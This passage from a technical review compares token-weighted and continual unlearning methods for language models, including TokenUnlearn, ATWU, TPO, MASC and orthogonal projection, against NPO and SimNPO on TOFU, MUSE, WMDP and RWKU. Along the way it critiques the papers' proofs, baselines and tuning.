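One of the five methods comes from *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026). It multiplies each token's gradient-ascent term by a weight based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. The idea is that names and dates are harder to predict than grammar. But a model can be uncertain about wording as well as facts. In one long TOFU answer about the professions of an author's parents, Yüce and colleagues found that the weight also highlighted "respectable", "both" and "had".

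Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, combine entropy with a masking test in a method called TokenUnlearn. It works in four steps:

1. The program hides all the nouns in the question and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token changes.
2. It calculates the entropy at each position.
3. It rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1 within the answer and adds them, with a weight of 0.7 for the masking result and 0.3 for entropy.
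4. It then either applies the unlearning loss only to the top 20% of tokens ("hard selection") or gives every token a weight that rises with its score ("soft weighting").

For NPO, the loss on each chosen token is the usual NPO formula with that token's probability in place of the whole answer's. In the 20-token example, hard selection keeps four tokens, and the fact gets half of the push if the scores are right. With soft weighting at the default temperature of 0.5, no token can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, so the fact's share is at most 45%.

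Wu and Zhou support the method with a signal-to-noise argument. They divide each token's gradient into signal, which removes the targeted knowledge, and noise, which only disturbs other abilities. An ordinary sequence-level loss adds up the noise from all $T$ tokens. Keeping only the $|K|$ tokens that carry the knowledge leaves the signal unchanged and improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor on the order of $T/|K|$, which is 10 in the example. With a fixed 20% of tokens, the improvement is closer to fivefold.

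The argument assumes much of its conclusion. It relies on the assumptions that tokens outside $K$ contribute nothing to forgetting on average and that the selected tokens include all of $K$. The proof also divides one upper bound on the noise by another, which does not establish a minimum improvement. The argument is a reasonable explanation of why selecting tokens might help, but it does not prove that selection does help.

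The experiments compare TokenUnlearn with NPO on TOFU and WMDP, but do not include a SimNPO baseline. On TOFU, hard selection reduced NPO's extraction strength on the forget set from 0.21 to 0.08 with Llama 2 and from 0.17 to 0.11 with Qwen 3. On the retain set, it raised extraction strength from 0.47 to 0.66 with Llama 2 and from 0.49 to 0.64 with Qwen 3. The gains on WMDP were smaller. Accuracy on biosecurity questions was 1.9 points lower than with ordinary NPO for Llama 2 and 1.8 points lower for Qwen 3, while MMLU scores were 2.1 and 4.5 points higher, respectively.

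Wu and Zhou describe the TOFU task as Forget10, but their scores look more like those for Forget01. Their Llama 2 model had a forget quality of about $10^{-7}$ before unlearning. Wang and colleagues report about $10^{-8}$ for the original Llama 2 model on the 1% task (Forget01) and $10^{-44}$ on the 10% task (Forget10). The comparison between methods is still valid, but it may be weak evidence of how they perform on large forget sets.

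### Learning the scores during unlearning

Yüce and colleagues train a scorer together with the model, in a method called Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU). The score of token $t$ is

$$g_t = \sigma(\langle w, h_t\rangle)$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal representation at that token and $w$ is a list of learned numbers. Training starts with $w$ at zero, so every token has a score of 0.5. The program then alternates between updating the model with fixed scores and updating the scorer with a fixed model.

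The scorer needs no labels because it learns from retain conflict, which is how hard it is to forget a token without harming the retain set. Retain training keeps restoring common words, so their forget loss stays high, while nothing restores an invented author's birthplace. The scorer lowers the total loss by giving higher scores to the tokens that the model has forgotten. A penalty keeps the average score near a chosen budget. Yüce and colleagues prove that, with the right budget, the best solution selects exactly the fact tokens. The proof assumes that the model can forget these tokens together with almost no harm to the retain set, and that forgetting any single filler token does more harm.

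ATWU's scores reached 75 in the ranking test, compared with 67 to 68 for the best alternatives. The method's main version uses its own forget loss, a variant of WGA, but the scores also fit into NPO and SimNPO. In NPO, the log-ratio becomes

$$\frac{|y|}{\sum_t g_t}\sum_t g_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;-\; \log\pi_{ref}(y|x)$$

The factor in front makes the weights add up to the response length, so the scores redistribute the push without changing its total. The last row of the 20-token example uses this weighting. The SimNPO version replaces the average log-probability with $\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t g_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ and has no such factor.

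Yüce and colleagues tested these versions on the same RWKU task as plain NPO and SimNPO:

| Measure | NPO | NPO with ATWU | SimNPO | SimNPO with ATWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget questions still answered (%) | 44.4 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 32.6 |
| Retain questions answered (%) | 40.1 | 42.8 | 46.2 | 50.1 |
| Unlearning quality | 8.5 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 37.8 |

Adding token weights improved forgetting and retention for both losses, and raised unlearning quality by 10.4 points for NPO and 15.7 for SimNPO. These are single runs, but they are the only direct test of token weights added to SimNPO. ATWU's own loss reached a higher unlearning quality, 58.7.

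The reference term might have held back the NPO version. Because ATWU leaves that term unweighted, the log-ratio can move away from zero without any forgetting. Suppose the model gives the two fact tokens of the 20-token answer a probability of 0.1 each and the filler tokens 0.9 each. Once the scores settle at 0.9 for the fact tokens and 0.05 for the filler, NPO's weight is only 0.15, even if the model has not changed. Applying the same scores to the reference term would avoid this.

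Yüce and colleagues report results for the NPO and SimNPO versions of ATWU only on RWKU. On TOFU, ATWU's main version had a greater advantage when the forget set was larger. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 50.0 for unlearning quality on Forget01, compared with 47.9 for SimNPO and 45.7 for NPO. On Forget10, it scored 91.7, compared with 62.8 for SimNPO and 43.0 for NPO. They attribute the small gain on Forget01 to the scorer having fewer examples to learn from and fewer updates.

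### Does token weighting remove length bias?

None of these studies reports results by response length, so any benefit for length bias is an inference from the formulas. The formulas do not promise equal treatment either. If ATWU's scores are 0.9 for fact tokens and 0.05 for filler, the initial coefficients for each of the two fact tokens are:

| Loss | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|
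| NPO | 1 | 1 |
| NPO with ATWU | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| SimNPO with ATWU | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| SimNPO with ATWU, divided by the sum of the scores | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The NPO version pushes almost three times as hard on the fact in the longer answer, because it shifts most of the filler's push onto the fact, and the longer answer has 18 filler tokens instead of three. The SimNPO version spares the filler but leaves the fourfold imbalance unchanged. The last row is a variant that nobody seems to have tested, which divides by the sum of the scores instead of the token count. This would make the push on the fact much more similar in the two answers.

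TokenUnlearn's hard selection has a different problem with short answers. It selects a fifth of the tokens, which is only one token in a 5-token answer, so it would miss half of a two-token fact.

*CALIBURN* claims robustness to length bias, and its nearest evidence compares two Harry Potter forget sets, the books in 2,048-token segments and the 132 short question-answer pairs. NPO and SimNPO forgot much less with the short pairs, while CALIBURN still worked well. But the short set also had far less text and a different format, and each run used only one kind of text, so no run combined short and long answers. NPO's result on the short pairs also depended heavily on $\beta$. In one set of runs, the knowledge score fell from 40.6 to 14.7 with a $\beta$ of 0.1 but was 41.4 with a $\beta$ of 0.2. The WMDP runs don't test this claim either if most documents reached the 512-token limit.

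If Wu and Zhou's signal-to-noise argument is right, token selection should help more as the answer gets longer while the fact stays the same size. A first check would be to score the shorter and longer halves of Forget10 separately, for both NPO and TokenUnlearn.

### Costs and missed tokens

The probability-based weights take little extra compute, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway. CALIBURN used 12% less peak memory than NPO because it has no reference model. TokenUnlearn needs an extra pass through the model with the masked text. Human or AI annotators could label the facts instead, but they would have to see the private or copyrighted text that the model is supposed to forget.

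ATWU's scorer is small, but how well it works depends on how it is trained. In ablations on Forget10, Yüce and colleagues trained a scorer on the original model and then froze it, and forget-set performance fell by only 35.0% instead of 70.5%. The original model predicts every memorized token almost perfectly, so the scorer has little to learn from. Updating the scorer at every step instead of every fifth step was just as harmful, with a drop of only 31.3%. A scorer taken from a finished unlearning run worked well in a new run, with a drop of 73.7%, but this requires unlearning twice.

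The more serious risk is choosing the wrong tokens, because a token with no weight keeps its probability unless other updates lower it. Wu and Zhou found that selecting 10% of tokens instead of 20% left knowledge in the model. They also warn that masking nouns can miss facts that a sentence expresses through pronouns or indirect references.

Masking can also select the wrong words. One TOFU question is about how the author Kalkidan Abera interacts with her readers, and the answer begins by repeating her name. When the name is masked in the question, the model can't copy it, so the name tokens may get the highest scores. TokenUnlearn would select seven of the answer's roughly 37 tokens. Llama 2 splits the name into five tokens, so only two of the seven might come from the words about social platforms and book signings, which answer the question.

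Pal and colleagues' keyword experiment suggests that a list of important words can be enough to remove a whole field of knowledge, where the same terms recur in many texts. A single fact about one person lacks this repetition, so if the scorer misses it, other texts will not make up for the error.

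## Remedies for large forget sets and repeated requests

Each remedy below mainly targets one cause of damage from long unlearning runs: too many updates, interference between examples, or the unlearning of ordinary words along with the facts. Tests of these remedies rarely show whether taking fewer steps or giving the retain loss more weight would have worked as well.

### Targeted preference optimization

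*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve three problems, including sensitivity to forget-set size. Its method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), separates the unwanted words in each forget answer from the general ones. For example, in "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", only the place is unwanted.

For TOFU, ChatGPT marks the unwanted words. Across three runs on Forget01, each pair of runs agreed on 87% to 91% of the words that either run had marked. The MUSE books are too long for ChatGPT, so a small model called DistilBERT predicts each word with only that word hidden. Words that it predicts correctly count as general.

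TPO then applies a different loss to each group. For the unwanted words $\hat y$, it lowers the logits, the model's raw scores before the softmax. With $z_i$ as the current logit of unwanted token $i$ and $z_i^{ref}$ as its logit before unlearning, the loss is

$$\ell_{LPL}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\hat y|}\big(z_i^{ref}-z_i\big)\right)$$

For the general words, TPO adds ordinary training, which keeps their probabilities high.

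Zhou and colleagues chose logits because a model can lower a token's probability just by raising the logits of other tokens. They suspect that NPO does this and so distorts predictions unrelated to the forgotten fact.

The formula also deals with one form of length bias. The initial push on each unwanted logit is $1/|\hat y|$, regardless of how many general words surround it. A two-token fact therefore gets the same initial push in a 5-token answer as in a 20-token one, whereas SimNPO's push is four times weaker in the longer answer. But lowering every logit by the same amount reduces the loss and leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the loss can fall without any forgetting.

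The conference version of Zhou and colleagues' TPO paper plots NPO's utility after each epoch of six updates on Forget05 alone. Utility falls from 0.76 to 0.11 over ten epochs of training without a retain loss. Zhou and colleagues cite this drop to motivate TPO and present it as a problem with large forget sets, but the forget set stays the same size throughout, so the drop does not by itself show an effect of size.

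Their ablations on Forget05 with Llama 2 test the parts of the method, with and without a retain loss:

| Loss | Forget quality, no retain loss | Utility, no retain loss | Forget quality, retain loss | Utility, retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| NPO on unwanted words only | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| SimNPO on unwanted words only | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
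| TPO | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Restricting NPO to the unwanted words hardly helped. The model still became worse at predicting the general words, although the loss did not penalize them, so the damage must have spread through shared weights. Training on the general words slowed the decline in utility considerably, and replacing NPO with the logit loss slowed it further.

Adding an ordinary retain loss to NPO achieved much of the same improvement, raising its utility from 0.11 to 0.56. When both methods used a retain loss, TPO's utility was 0.14 higher. TPO's advantage in forget quality is less impressive, because the p-values correspond to gaps from the retrained model of about 0.065 for TPO and 0.105 for NPO. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, utility was almost equal, at 0.61 for TPO and 0.60 for NPO. Zhou and colleagues do not report a run that gives the retain loss more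 weight.

Tuning may also have favoured TPO. Zhou and colleagues searched for the best $\beta$ for TPO on each forget set but kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for NPO. Their SimNPO run with a retain loss barely qualified as unlearning, while Fan and colleagues reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the same task.

Across the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks, TPO's forget quality with Llama 2 stayed above 0.9, which allows a gap of up to about 0.13 on Forget01 but less than 0.05 on Forget10. Choosing the epoch with the highest forget quality made such small gaps easier to reach. TPO kept over 85% of the original utility on the two smaller sets and 70% on Forget10, so it reduced the problem but did not remove it. The comparison across sizes leaves out the versions with a retain loss, so it doesn't show how much TPO still adds on Forget10.

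On MUSE, the retain loss mattered more than the choice of words. Without it, the model lost all knowledge of the retain set under TPO, on both News and Books. The general words in long forget texts evidently can't replace a separate retain set. With the retain loss, TPO scored 42 for retained knowledge on Books in the conference version, compared with 53 for SimNPO and 11 for NPO. On News, the three scores were within four points of each other, but TPO had by far the best privacy leakage, at −6 compared with 110 for NPO and −97 for SimNPO.

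### Stopping when the unwanted tokens lose their lead

Margin self-correction (MASC), the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, addresses the number of updates. It compares each token in a forget answer with the $k$ alternatives that the model currently finds most likely. If $S$ is the set of alternatives, the token's margin and loss are

$$m_t=\beta z(y_t)-\log\sum_{v\in S}e^{\beta z(v)},\qquad \ell_t=\frac{\max\big(0,\;m_t-\tau+\eta\big)}{\eta},\qquad \tau=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

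The threshold $\rho$ is the share of probability that the token may keep among itself and its rivals, and $\eta$ adds a small safety buffer. On TOFU, with $k=10$, $\rho=0.7$, $\eta=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, the push on the token's logit stays constant until the token's share falls below about 0.65, and then it ends. NPO's push would weaken gradually over the same range. A retain term keeps the model's predictions on other data close to the original ones.

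The same margin determines when training stops. During training, the program checks 8 to 16 forget examples outside the current batch and calculates the proportion of tokens whose share is still above $\rho$. Training ends when the average proportion falls to a chosen limit, which was 47.5% on TOFU, 55% on MUSE News and 10% on MUSE Books.

This rule limits verbatim copying. If a 20-token TOFU answer meets the limit, at least 11 of its tokens have a probability of at most 0.7, so the whole answer has a probability of at most $0.7^{11}$, or 2%. But the other nine tokens could include the entire fact, and the model could also state it in different words.

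MASC stopped after an average of 80 steps on TOFU, 69 on News and 40 on Books, with standard deviations across runs of 6.5, 16.7 and 0 steps. On TOFU, MASC took 88 seconds to unlearn, compared with 542 for SimNPO and 856 for NPO. Some of this speed came from training only a small set of added weights. Updating the whole model took 141 seconds and gave similar results.

The quality of the results depended on the task:

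| Measure | Retrained | NPO with retain term | SimNPO | MASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, knowledge of forget set | 32.6 | 51.8 | 45.8 | 19.4 |
| News, knowledge of retain set | 55.3 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| Books, knowledge of forget set | 30.3 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 30.9 |
| Books, knowledge of retain set | 68.7 | 67.7 | 47.8 | 65.3 |

On Books, MASC came close to the retrained model on both measures. On News, it forgot too much and kept less of the retain set than either baseline. It did resist quantization, which stores the weights with less precision and can bring back forgotten text. After 4-bit quantization, SimNPO's verbatim memorization on Books rose from 0 to 71, while MASC's stayed at about 0.9.

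*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* applies MASC's stopping measure to SimNPO and GradDiff, where it hardly changes, so the rule would not stop those methods early. A shorter run might still suit them, but the paper does not include the obvious control of stopping NPO or SimNPO at various earlier steps and comparing the results. MASC's stopping rule is also sensitive to its settings. With 1,000 alternatives instead of 10, training stopped at step 74 rather than 82, and word overlap with the forgotten answers rose from 0.30 to 0.64.

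"Scale" in the title refers to model size. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the fitted trends imply that utility after unlearning grows by about half for both MASC and SimNPO, with little change in forgetting. The only TOFU task was Forget10, so these experiments don't show how the stopping rule responds to a larger forget set. On Forget10, MASC's forget quality was about 0.0000003, far below the usual threshold of 0.05, although NPO and SimNPO scored even lower.

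### When requests arrive one after another

When deletion requests arrive separately, a developer has to unlearn from a model that has already been through unlearning. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, compared successive requests with unlearning each one separately from the original model. For the same amount of forgetting, successive unlearning reduced utility more, and the gap grew with each request, an effect they call cascading degradation. Earlier requests have already weakened the model's memory of later forget data, so the usual amount of training is excessive.

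When removal requests repeat, the choice of reference model affects how much NPO overshoots. Suppose earlier requests have lowered the average token probability of a 20-token answer from nearly 1 to 0.7 before anyone asks for its removal. If NPO takes the current model as its new reference, the answer's gradient weight starts at 1. If it keeps the original model and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight starts at about 0.66. SimNPO, which uses no reference model, starts at 0.58 with a $\beta$ of 2.5. These calculations, made for this report, suggest that SimNPO should overshoot less than NPO with a refreshed reference.

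Fan and colleagues tested successive unlearning requests on MUSE News and found that, at each request, SimNPO left the model with less knowledge of the forget set and more of the retain set than NPO did. SimNPO doesn't use a reference model, but the two losses also differ in length normalization and tuning, so the reference model may not be the reason.

SimNPO still deteriorates over a sequence of unlearning requests. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), SimNPO's score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first News request to 0.298 after the fourth, while its forgetting score rose from 0.556 to 1. Adding a term that separates the model's internal representations of forget data kept the retained knowledge score nearly steady, from 0.423 to 0.410 over the same requests. However, the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604, and the two methods finished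 with similar overall scores. SimNPO with a lighter version of the term collapsed by the third request.

Larger requests seem to make the decline worse. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that NPO performed fairly well at first on sequences of 5% and 10% TOFU requests, then degraded significantly. Larger requests also remove more authors in total and leave a smaller retain set, so this result does not isolate the effect of request size.

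A cleaner test would compare unlearning a large set of examples in one request with unlearning the same examples over several rounds. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) divides Forget10's 400 examples into five rounds of 80, a split that would suit this test. Word overlap for its method, DareU, stayed close to the retrained model's throughout, but this does not show how NPO or SimNPO would perform.

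### Orthogonal projection

In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) try to stop successive requests from interfering. Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), relies on the fact that updating a linear layer's weights $W$ by $\Delta W$ changes its output for an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. If this product is zero, the layer's output for that input stays the same.

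After each request, COP records the inputs that the forget examples produce at every linear layer and compresses them into a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $V$. For the next request, it removes those directions from the gradient $G$:

$$\tilde G = G\,(I-VV^\top)$$

The program applies this to the forget and retain gradients together, so later forget updates can't unlearn forgotten examples any further and later retain updates can't restore them. COP doesn't store the old forget sets or their gradients.

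The protection is exact only under strict conditions, which the experiments did not meet. Compression discarded some directions, the AdamW optimizer altered the updates after projection, and updates to some weights were not projected. The model's behavior on earlier examples could therefore still drift.

Belieni and colleagues split Forget05 into five requests of two authors each and trained for 10 epochs per request. Word overlap in the last column covers the forget questions from all five requests:

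| Model and loss | Utility after request 1 | After request 3 | After request 5 | Forget overlap after request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, NPO | 0.584 | 0.535 | 0.496 | 0.32 |
| Llama 1B, NPO with COP | 0.575 | 0.560 | 0.532 | 0.30 |
| Llama 1B, SimNPO | 0.537 | 0.470 | 0.463 | 0.36 |
| Llama 1B, SimNPO with COP | 0.535 | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B, NPO | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.456 | 0.21 |
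| Llama 3B, NPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3B, SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.569 | 0.554 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B, SimNPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.608 | 0.600 | 0.38 |

From the third request onward, utility was higher with COP for both losses and both models, though the difference for NPO with the 3B model was only 0.001 at the third request. The results are more convincing for SimNPO, where COP reduced the utility lost between the first and fifth requests by about three-quarters in both models, with only slightly weaker forgetting.

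The NPO comparison is harder to interpret. COP has nothing to protect during the first request, yet the 3B model's utility after that request was already 0.044 lower with COP. Belieni and colleagues chose each version's settings separately, based on the result after the fifth request, so the two NPO versions probably trained with different settings. The version with COP ended with higher utility but also more word overlap on the forgotten questions.

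The same test on RWKU used five requests, each covering four real people. SimNPO's utility ended at 0.720 with COP and 0.620 without it. NPO's utility was lower with COP than without it until the fifth request, when both were about 0.60, but COP led to much more forgetting. This test used the same retain questions for training and for measuring utility, so its scores are weaker evidence of general retention than TOFU's.

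COP targets interference between requests, but Belieni and colleagues did not test whether a simpler change would also reduce the damage. Every run used a retain weight of 1 and 10 epochs per request. The five requests take about 20 updates each, or roughly 100 in total, compared with about 62 for one 10-epoch run on all of Forget05. A run with 12 updates per request would show how much of the decline comes from the extra training. Removing the same number of random directions would also be a useful control, since any projection weakens the updates. All the results come from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

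The method can add up to 256 protected directions per layer with each request, and most layers of the 1B model have 2,048 input directions. If every request added all 256, those layers could no longer change after eight requests. A lower limit would allow more requests, but it preserved less utility in the tests on TOFU.
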